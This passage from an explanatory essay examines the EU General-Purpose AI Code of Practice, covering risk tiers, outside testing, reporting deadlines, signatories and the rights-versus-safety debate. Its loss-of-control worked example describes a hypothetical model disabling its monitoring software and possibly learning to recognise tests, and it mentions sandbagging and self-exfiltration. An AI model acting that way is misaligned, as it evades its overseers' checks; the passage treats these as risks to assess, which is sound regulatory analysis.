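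After a serious inquiry, a provider can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. Even if it finds that the risk of losing control is low, it must still analyse that risk and set measurable limits for it. Fundamental rights are mainly left to the open inquiry, which caused disputes during the drafting.

### From analysis to a decision

For each risk on its list, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. It gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, and then tests the model itself.

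For these tests, the Code requires evaluators to try to bring out everything the model can do, by fine-tuning it, improving the prompts or giving it tools, at least as well as the people who might misuse it could. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They need enough time and suitable access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Even good tests may not be reliable for a model that surpasses its testers.

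The provider then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It can express the estimate in percentages and euros or with a label such as "moderate".

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider compares these results with the risk tiers in its framework. A tier is a measurable level of risk, defined mainly by what the model can do. For each of the four fixed risks, the provider must define at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also leave a safety margin, because the tests may have missed something, safeguards may fail, and the model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.

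The Code leaves each provider to choose its own tiers and acceptable level of risk, and to justify them to the AI Office. In principle, two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions, and both claim to follow the Code. The main constraint is that the tiers must be "appropriate", which gives the AI Office some room to object.

If the risks are unacceptable, the provider may not proceed. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance decision. Safeguards can include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access at first to vetted users. They must withstand attempts to get around them.

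Security measures are meant to stop anyone from stealing the model. They must at least withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. Such a group resembles a capable criminal gang more than a foreign intelligence service, but the provider must also consider any other attackers it expects. Insiders also count as a threat, and the Code's definition of an insider includes the model itself. These requirements don't apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

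### When outsiders must test the model

Both the provider's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk. The outside evaluators must not depend on the provider, financially or otherwise. Appendix 3.5 allows the provider to do without them in only two situations.

If the provider searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find anyone suitable, it may continue. But it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

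The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not introduce materially different risk scenarios, and it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must also be no other known reason to expect the risk to increase materially. A cheaper version of last year's model might well qualify, but a model that clearly advances the frontier in the capabilities that create a risk should not.

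The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment. However, a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 also qualifies if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer can therefore use a model that never went through the Code's process to show that a later one needs no outside testing. This exception should matter less as models from before July 2025 fall further behind the frontier.

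After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Reports, responsibilities and incidents

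The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must contain a detailed case for why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. It must also include the test results, at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The samples let the AI Office see some of what the model did, in addition to the scores the provider gave it. The provider must also describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including whether it will use other AI to do so.

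The public gets much less information, because the provider publishes only summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

The company must make someone responsible for each part of this process. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee oversees the process, and executives such as the head of research manage the risks that their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them but must not also run research or products. An audit function checks whether the whole process works. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities.

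The Code's time limits for reporting a serious incident start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, even indirectly, is enough to start them.

| What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm its framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release |
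| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirming it |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds to doubt it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
| Update the Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions |
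| Report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | Within 5 days |
| Report a death | Within 10 days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |
| Follow up on an incident | Every four weeks until it is resolved, with a final report within 60 days after that |

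The 15-day rule partly connects these duties to individual rights. If the laboratory learned that its model had led employers to discriminate unlawfully, it would probably have to tell the AI Office, though it would not have to tell the applicants.

### Loss of control, from identification to release

Suppose the laboratory has trained a successor to the model in the recruitment tool. The new model can work alone for days on software projects. The laboratory wants to sell access to it and use it for its own research. Loss of control is on the fixed list, so the laboratory has to assess that risk. The figures below are invented, but the steps come from the Code.

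The laboratory writes several scenarios. In one, the model is working on the laboratory's own servers and switches off the software that monitors it because the monitoring slows down its task. Nobody notices, and over time the laboratory loses track of what its AI agents are doing.

To test this, evaluators give the model 200 long tasks in an isolated environment where the monitoring hinders its work. The model switches the monitoring off in six tasks, or 3%. The laboratory expects to run 10,000 comparable tasks a month, which suggests about 300 attempts. A second monitor on separate machines catches 99% of attempts in tests, which would leave about three unnoticed a month, or 36 a year.

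The laboratory's framework has three tiers for loss of control. Models in tier 1 need frequent human help with long projects, those in tier 2 can finish such projects alone, and those in tier 3 can also copy themselves to outside servers and keep running there. The new model has reached tier 2 but has failed every test for tier 3. For tier 2, the framework allows at most six unnoticed cases a year. The laboratory divides this by three as a safety margin, so its estimate must not exceed two a year.

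The first estimate of 36 unnoticed cases a year is far too many, so the laboratory may not sell the model or use it internally. It trains the model to leave the monitoring alone, tests it again and finds no tampering in 200 runs. But as a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 200 runs, that limit is 1.5%, or 18 unnoticed cases a year. The laboratory needs about 3,000 runs without tampering to lower the limit to 0.1%, or 1.2 cases a year. The Code lists sample size and statistical power among its signs of a valid evaluation, so the AI Office could fairly ask about the number of runs.

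The clean runs could also mean either that the model no longer tampers with monitoring or that it has learned to recognise the test. The Code requires providers to describe the limitations of their safeguards, and gives the example that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. The laboratory would have to discuss this in its report and probably look for other evidence, such as tests that more closely resemble ordinary work.

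Because the new model is more capable than its predecessor, the laboratory can't use the "similarly safe" exception, so outside evaluators have to test it too. If they find nothing worse, and the laboratory also judges the other systemic risks and the overall risk acceptable, it may release the model. Its Model Report should name the conditions that would make the argument fail. One is heavier use, because at 50,000 tasks a month the same calculation gives six unnoticed cases a year, three times the limit.

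The AI Office receives the report by the day of release, but the Code does not require the Office to approve the release. The laboratory also chose the limit of six cases itself. If its framework had accepted 120 cases a year, the original model would have passed with the same safety margin, and the AI Office would have had to argue that the limit was inappropriate.

### What signing the Code does

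Following the Code does not prove that a provider complies with the Act. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard drawn up at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but following the Code creates no such presumption. The recitals of the AI Omnibus, on EUR-Lex, describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and its amendments removed the Commission's power to approve them through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that the Commission had already given the Code a favourable opinion on 1 August 2025.

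The main benefit of signing is an easier relationship with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Commission promised that for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would not treat signatories as breaking the rules if they had not yet implemented everything in the Code. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office is supposed to review the Code at least every two years.

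A provider that doesn't sign the Code still has all four duties under Article 55 and must show the Commission that it fulfils them by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects such a provider to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. As the Commission maintains, the Code formally creates no new obligations, but in practice a company that rejects it may well have to explain every important difference between its own approach and the Code's.

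### Who has signed

In late 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version of the list had 28 names. Eight of those companies, none of them a major model developer, no longer appear, and one company has joined. The total is a poor measure of the Code's reach because many of the signatories probably have no model in the systemic-risk class.

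*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before the Commission could begin imposing fines, OpenAI set out how its safety and security work corresponds to the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can rely on the Code for its Article 55 duties but must show another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

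Meta refused to sign the Code, objecting that it holds back innovation and that European AI policy is going in the wrong direction (Euronews, 2025). The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. If any of these companies puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will have to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

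## The case for individual rights, and its supporters' view of the Code

Under the Code, frontier developers answer to the AI Office, and the applicant whom the supermarket rejected has no role. The ethics community, meaning researchers and groups who put discrimination, accountability and fundamental rights first, thinks that people affected by AI need powers of their own, which is why many in it defend the right to an explanation despite its gaps. In 2025 they also fought over which risks the Code would require developers to assess, and got part of what they wanted.

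### Why a rejected applicant needs reasons

The argument for the right starts from the harm to individuals. A bias that may look like a small difference in error rates to the firm selling a ranking tool can keep an applicant from getting a job. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) lists credit, insurance, employment, housing and digital services among the areas where AI increasingly shapes such decisions. BEUC, the umbrella organisation for more than 40 national consumer groups, campaigned for Article 86 while legislators were negotiating the Act.

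Supporters argue that if particular people suffer the harm, those people must be able to contest the decision. The applicant often knows things the institution doesn't, for instance that she supervised staff for 26 months, not eight. Supporters also hold that anyone with this much power over other people's lives should have to answer to them. EU law partly supports this view, since Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy for violations of rights under EU law.

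A person can't contest a decision properly without knowing the reasons for it. BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued in 2019 that the right a person wants to use often determines what she needs to see. She has to see a mistake to have it corrected, and she has to see which factors counted to challenge discrimination. BEUC's paper also relies on *Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22), in which the EU Court of Justice held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

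Finally, supporters argue that having to give reasons disciplines institutions. A bank that must explain its refusals needs criteria it is willing to put in writing, which should make it drop any it couldn't defend. The duty is the same whether the bank uses a clerk with a points table or a frontier model, so nobody has to predict what next year's models will be able to do or keep a computation threshold up to date.

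This last premise has the least evidence. BEUC expects the extra scrutiny to push companies towards safer systems and away from discriminatory criteria, but gives no measurements. A company might well improve the letters explaining its decisions more than the criteria it uses to make them.

An explanation given to one person can also reveal only some kinds of bias. If the supermarket explains that the tool gave no credit for years without paid work, that letter may be enough to start a claim that the tool disadvantages women. But no single letter would reveal that a tool shortlists 9% of one group and 10% of an equally qualified one. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level would require results from about 13,500 applicants in each group. No applicant has those figures, but a regulator could demand them, so it matters a good deal whether an explanation can prompt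 it to investigate.

### What BEUC wants the explanation to contain

BEUC wants deployers to disclose at least the AI system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data it used, any other inputs, and how these led to the particular outcome. The supermarket would have to tell the applicant that the tool ranks people for interview, that it used her job titles and employment dates, that the supermarket chose the criteria, and how these produced her score of 58.

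BEUC goes further and wants the explanation to enable people to spot breaches of the AI Act itself, such as a missing notice, ineffective human oversight, biased data or poor validation. They could then complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, or turn to other laws, such as those on equal treatment or unfair commercial practices. BEUC relies on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the GDPR ruling on the refused phone contract, in which the Court judged what counts as "meaningful information" by what the person needs it for. Article 86 also uses the word "meaningful", so BEUC argues that the same test applies.

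That argument works well for human oversight, because the supermarket has to explain the tool's role anyway, and an honest explanation would reveal that nobody read the applications below 40th place. It works less well for biased or unvalidated data, because Article 86 covers only the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the supermarket may not know how the software firm or the laboratory tested for bias. In its paper, BEUC also calls for a right to request human intervention, which the GDPR provides in some cases and Article 86 does not.

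Even supporters doubt that the right will do much as it stands. BEUC fears that without clear guidelines it will become a purely formal obligation. It wants the guidelines to tell deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. It also wants a deployer that thinks it owes no explanation to have to give reasons for refusing, within a short fixed time. A deadline would help, because Article 86 sets none. But guidelines don't bind the courts, so a company that wants to give only a brief explanation could still argue for a narrow reading. If the guidelines prove insufficient, BEUC would like legislators to consider clarifying the law.

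Others in this community find the right too narrow, mainly because of the exemptions for preparatory tools, which AlgoSoc expects companies to stretch. A more basic criticism is that individual rights rely too much on individuals. Writing about the GDPR in 2017, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation, so it can give a false impression of control. They put more hope in impact assessments, certification and bodies that act on behalf of many people. Their criticism applies to Article 86 too. Most of the 590 people whom the supermarket didn't interview will probably never ask why. Providing explanations automatically would partly solve this, although someone would still have to read them and act.

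### How discrimination left the required list

A job applicant can contest only the final hiring decision, so rights groups wanted the Code to cover the underlying AI model. If a frontier model unfairly rates women lower, thousands of hiring tools built on it may do the same. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compared general-purpose models to car engines. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying every type of car that contains it.

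The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final version. The place of rights risks changed as follows.

| Version | Number of risks that every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six | On the required list | Providers may consider large-scale privacy breaches; drafters ask how to treat the sexual material |
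| Second draft | Five | On the required list | Providers commit to considering them when they look for further risks |
| Third draft | Four | On a list for "potential consideration" | On the same list |
| Final Code | Four | An example in the open inquiry that every provider must carry out | Also examples in that inquiry |

Rights groups were unhappy even with the first draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, took part in the consultations. Its submission objected that the list put catastrophic risks of unclear likelihood, with cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction at the top, ahead of rights violations for which there was already evidence (CDT, 2024). By late 2026, the reported capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had made this criticism hard to sustain for cyber offence, though this doesn't mean discrimination deserved a lower place.

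The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a discrimination risk that closely fits our recruitment tool. The risk covers the use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and applications that inherit illegal discriminatory patterns from the model they run on. The third draft, of March 2025, dropped this risk from the required list.

The change moved discrimination from the required list of risks to an optional one. People often describe it as moving rights risks in general, but privacy was never on the required list. The risks on the optional list were also not entirely optional. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues still told signatories to select any other risk that was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But providers judged whether a risk met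 these conditions, so this duty was probably close to optional in practice.

Providers had to define risk tiers, including an unacceptable one, for the four remaining risks. Tiers became optional for all other risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) treats the change as the loss of a red line, because a provider no longer had to specify a level of discrimination at which it would withhold a model. Outside assessors would not have made up for this, since they only had to examine the risks the provider selected.

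### The drafters' reasons and the replies

Oliver and colleagues gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted it to contain only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other rules dealt with them better, naming the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

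Two weeks later, the legislators who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the first reason. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) represented the Council presidency and four political groups in the European Parliament. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, they told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, that the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the systemic-risk class with the question of which risks providers must assess. Capabilities help to determine which models belong in the class. Once a model is in the class, they argued, its provider has to assess all systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights, whether or not they come from exceptional capabilities.

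The Act's wording weakens the legislators' argument. Article 3(65) first defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, but the legislators left those words out and quoted only the later part of the definition, which mentions fundamental rights. Negotiators' later statements about their intentions can't replace the text they adopted. Still, the recitals list discrimination and privacy among possible systemic risks, and it is hard to see why legislators would have included them if almost no such risk could qualify.

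Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) give a better reply in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Two of them belonged to the Code's working groups, and Caroli had worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser. They argue that large-scale adoption alone can create risks to rights, and give the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek says R1's training stayed below the computation threshold, but the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk because of its number of users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and ignored the risk of harmful bias. It would be odd to regulate a model because it is widely used and then disregard the harm its wide use causes.

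CDT also tried to meet the drafters' own criterion by showing that some discrimination grows with capability. It cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. This supports the critics on the looser reading of "specific" but not on the strict one, because the researchers found the prejudice in small models too. The models they tested are also several generations old.

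As for the other laws, CDT went through them one by one and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover a product outside the listed uses, even if it runs on the most powerful model available. Where they do apply, the software firm only has to deal with risks it can reduce through its own design or by providing information, so a bias built into the laboratory's model may escape. The third draft didn't require the laboratory to tell the firm how it had checked its data for bias.
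- Under the Digital Services Act, only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and contains no duty to assess such risks.
- The GDPR covers personal data, but authorities have to decide case by case whether it applies to a particular model.

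These gaps matter most for general chatbots, which usually fall outside the high-risk rules. The drafters had a stronger case on hiring, because the Act regulates recruitment tools in detail and ordinary discrimination law applies to employers whatever software they use. Even there, a software firm that finds a bias in its tool may be unable to remove it from someone else's model.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the children's rights group 5Rights and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, made some of the same points in a joint letter, *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They also responded to the argument that the Code should build on companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy. According to the signatories, all but one of these frameworks made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and Meta's and Google's left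 out bias. A code built on these frameworks would have the same gaps.

The signatories feared that the drafters were under great pressure to shorten the Code so that more companies would sign it. Benifei, who had led the negotiations on the Act in Parliament, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the changes. Neither offered direct evidence, and the drafters' legal reason was at least plausible.

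The ethics and safety communities also seem to have agreed in part, since The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on the risks of advanced AI, signed the letter too. The signatories asked the drafters to put fundamental rights and the protection of children alongside loss of control and weapons risks, not in place of them.

### What the final Code gave them

The final *Safety and Security Chapter* kept the four required risks and did not restore discrimination to the list. Under the open inquiry, however, every provider must look for rights risks, even if it then concludes that none of them is systemic. The objectors therefore gained a procedural duty, but their reading of "specific" was mostly not adopted.

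In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works on video and technology, called the final Code more balanced than the drafts and welcomed its broader approach to systemic risk. But it thought the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests for stronger rights protections, and it wanted a more robust requirement for outside evaluation.

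Benifei and his colleague Michael McNamara were more positive. They thought the Code had struck a balance between industry and civil society despite heavy lobbying, and they urged all providers to sign it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025).

Both men nevertheless joined Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak in a complaint about how the Code was finalised. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the five members of Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of provisions on public transparency, and that the rules on assessing and mitigating risk had been weakened. They objected that nobody had consulted Parliament about these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft. The technology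 trade association CCIA Europe also criticised the Code, complaining in a press release that Andrews cites that it was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

The two positions are compatible. Benifei thought he and his allies had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, but companies can now publish less about how they apply those provisions. A rights group that wants to know whether a developer took discrimination seriously has to rely on the published summary.

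### The delay to the high-risk rules

In November 2025, shortly before the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, more than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions published an open letter against the wider package of changes to EU digital law, which they regarded as a historic rollback of digital rights. In a milder joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, supported simpler rules in principle but were concerned about postponing the high-risk requirements while AI was developing so quickly.

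The same package did meet one of the objectors' demands. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. This somewhat supports the drafters' view that other rules can handle such risks better than the Code. But the Act contained no such ban when the drafters made that argument in March 2025, so the objectors were right about the gap.

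The delay has weakened the drafters' argument for leaving discrimination to the Act's chapters on AI systems. When they made that choice, the rules for hiring tools were due to apply one year after developers' duties under Article 55. The gap is now 28 months. During that period, a developer can decline to treat discrimination in hiring as a systemic risk on the grounds that it belongs under the high-risk rules, even though those rules don't yet apply. Discrimination law and the GDPR still bind employers, but applicants have to find out for themselves whether they have a case.

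## The case for systemic-risk duties, and its supporters' view of explanation rights

The safety community, meaning researchers and groups whose priority is preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control of AI, worries mainly about harms that no complaint could remedy, so it wants developers to face duties before a model goes on sale. By contrast, an applicant rejected by a biased ranking tool can still complain, sue and apply elsewhere.

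### Why the duties come before release

Many industries have become safer by learning from accidents. Siméon Campos, founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of aviation in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025). Aviation engineers concentrated on mechanical failures until incident reports showed that people caused most accidents. Airlines could learn this way because even the worst crash did limited damage. But an engineered pandemic might kill millions before anybody understood the cause, and an AI that had copied itself beyond its developer's reach might be impossible to switch off.

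When the possible damage is that large, the threat of having to pay for it is a poor deterrent. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing €5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is €5 billion, so it would be worth spending up to that much to remove the risk. But if the company's assets are €200 billion, it can't lose more than that, and its expected loss is only €200 million. Lawsuits alone would give it reason to spend at most a twenty-fifth of what the risk justifies. Economists call this the judgement-proof problem, and it applies to fines as well as compensation.

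The developer is also the only company in the chain that can change the model itself. In our example, the software firm can filter the recruitment tool's output and the supermarket can stop using it, but neither can retrain the laboratory's model. Filters are an unreliable substitute for changing the model. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that there are a huge number of ways to trick a model into giving up dangerous information, and that the only way to find one is by trying. He has an interest in how governments regulate his company, but he is describing a weakness of its own products here.

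Outsiders can test a model if its developer gives them access, but only the developer can retrain the model or withhold it from release. Once the developer has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall them.

If all this is right, the duties have to bind the developer before release. The Code's recitals, which appear on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, add that by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered or overwritten, so the company has to start keeping records earlier. The recitals also invoke the precautionary principle, saying that where science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment of a risk, providers should take into account where current trends in research and adoption are heading.

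The precautionary principle doesn't specify how much precaution to take. If the chance of disaster in the example were one in a million, the expected damage would be €5 million, and a modest testing programme might cost more than it saved. Nobody has the accident statistics to choose between the two figures. Safety advocates can fairly reply that this uncertainty is a reason to make companies investigate, because they are the ones who can reduce it.

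Carnegie Endowment (2025) raises the further problem that the model may be the wrong thing to regulate. Powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, and their risks increasingly depend on the combination. The Code partly addresses this by requiring providers to consider the software and computing resources that others will foreseeably add, but providers can't foresee everything their customers will build.

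The argument also implies that duties that start at release may start too late, because an AI could escape its developer's control while the company is using it for its own research. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), calls this a crucial gap, because the Act covers only models placed on the EU market. The gap is narrower for a model that the laboratory intends to sell, since the Code also covers that model's development. But if a laboratory keeps its best model entirely to itself, the duties may never apply to that model.

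Experts agree at least in part on what the duties should contain. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts on possible measures, and the best-rated ones won more than 60% agreement in all four risk areas it covered. The experts stressed external scrutiny, proactive evaluation and transparency. These are opinions about what would work, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

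### What the chairs asked for

Nine independent experts led the drafting of the safety chapter. The three chairs were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Matthias Samwald, an Austrian professor who works on AI evaluation. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs issued a joint statement in which they called their chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". Most of the statement was about what the Commission still had to do.

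Their main concern was scope. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the computation threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider criteria based on capabilities, and give companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. According to Campos, the chairs had publicly suggested raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 operations. The Commission had not done so by July 2026.

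The chairs also asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This is the strict reading of "systemic risk" that rights groups had opposed a few months earlier. The request makes sense if the aim is to focus a small regulator on the worst dangers, but it would mean less attention to risks such as discrimination in hiring.

Their other requests were mostly about the regulator's capacity:

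- They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They recommended copying the UK's AI Security Institute, which headhunts technical experts and pays them far more than civil servants usually earn.
- They wanted a foresight unit, because they had found that it was nobody's job at the AI Office to follow what was happening at the frontier.
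- They wanted a dedicated channel through which employees of AI companies could report problems anonymously.
- They wanted reviews of the Code at regular intervals, for example every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases.

The chairs don't ask for a stricter chapter in their statement. They had just negotiated the text, so they were unlikely to criticise it on the day it came out. Others in the safety community were freer to do so.

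### Complaints about the Code, and the replies

SaferAI viewed the Code favourably. Papadatos pointed out that no company's own safety framework had covered all four risks that the Code requires companies to address. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. Campos complained that companies had been picking whichever practices suited them, and he welcomed the requirement to estimate risks as well as measure capabilities. He was more hopeful about the Code improving the best companies' methods than about it forcing the worst to behave well, which he thought the EU would struggle to do alone.

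The most serious complaint is that developers set their own limits. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* counted the word "appropriate" 107 times in the safety section of the third draft and asked who would decide what it meant. Papadatos contrasts this with aviation, where the US regulator accepts at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation regulators can check that limit against decades of flights. Papadatos wants regulators to set explicit limits for AI eventually, but concedes that this would be hard now because AI risk management is too immature.

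CSET's partial defence is that companies must set their criteria in advance, so they can't loosen them when a profitable release is approaching. But the Code does allow a company to update its framework, though it must record what it changed and why, and show the AI Office the result. Campos describes a case from before the Code applied, in which Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had revised its view of the risk, while Campos suspected that it wasn't ready to meet the old standard. The Code would have restricted that change because it requires protection against insiders, but it sets no comparable limit on the acceptable risk of losing control.

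CSET itself criticises how little companies have to publish. They must publish their summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as necessary. Papadatos regards even this as significant progress, because several companies had published no framework.

Campos says the public will probably not see the risk estimates that companies give the AI Office. A company might, for example, report that the chance of somebody using its model to kill more than 1,000 people is between 1% and 10%. He suspects that some laboratories already make such estimates, but none publishes them, for fear of bad press. Companies may therefore be franker in confidential reports than in public ones, but neither outside researchers nor the people at risk can check the reasoning. Campos hoped that other governments, including the US government, would require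 more.

Campos counts whistleblower protection among the Code's biggest failures. He says that three drafts included requirements for it and that the drafters cut them from the last one, probably under pressure from a large company, though he isn't sure. The Code's passage on risk culture and the EU's general whistleblower law remain. The chairs' request for a reporting channel suggests that they also thought this wasn't enough.

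These writers disagree less about outside evaluation than one might expect. Papadatos praises the requirement as an answer to the worry that companies assess their own models, and doesn't discuss the exceptions. Campos defends the exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. If a company trains three sizes of the same model and shows that the largest is safe, he sees little point in repeating the whole process for the other two. That reasoning is good for his example, but weaker when the company compares its new model with another company's, or with one that never went through the Code's process. WITNESS, the human-rights organisation, wanted a stronger requirement, so the rights side also called for more outside testing.

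The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, was less content with how the text had developed. Its head of EU policy, Risto Uuk, wrote *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* with Laura Caroli, the former parliamentary adviser who had also defended the inclusion of rights risks in the Code. Caroli and Uuk (2025) argued that the drafters had already weakened the Code substantially to accommodate industry, but they still wanted it to take effect on time.

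### What safety writers have said about explanations and oversight

The chairs don't mention the right to an explanation in their statement, and neither do Papadatos, Campos, or Caroli and Uuk in their comments on the Code. All of them were discussing a document for model developers that is unrelated to Article 86, so their silence doesn't show that they think the right is useless.

Amodei comes closest to discussing explanation rights. He observes that the law requires explainable decisions in some fields, such as mortgage assessment, which prevents lenders from using models that nobody can see inside. He doesn't object to such laws, and presents them as a commercial reason to invest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He says Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage in industries where explanations are valuable. But he thinks it is too early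 to make companies examine their models this way, because it isn't clear what a law should require.

His point suggests that explanation rights could lead to funding for research that the safety community wants anyway. But Article 86 is a weak incentive for that research, because a bank can often meet its duty without knowing anything about the model's internal computation.

*What is the EU AI Act*, a 2021 post on the forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI safety, summarised reactions there to the Commission's first proposal. The reactions were mixed, but people often praised the human oversight requirements, under which high-risk systems had to respond to a human operator and have built-in constraints they couldn't override. The post describes this as a working off-switch. These readers seem to have valued oversight mainly as practice in keeping AI under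 control, whereas rights groups value it as protection for the person being assessed.

They also liked that the proposal justified regulation by the need to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Their main criticism was that every definition assumed AI would be narrow and specialised. They wanted the law to cover general systems, harm to society as a whole, and AI that companies use internally. The Act now covers the first two. The proposal contained no right to an explanation, so they had none to comment on.

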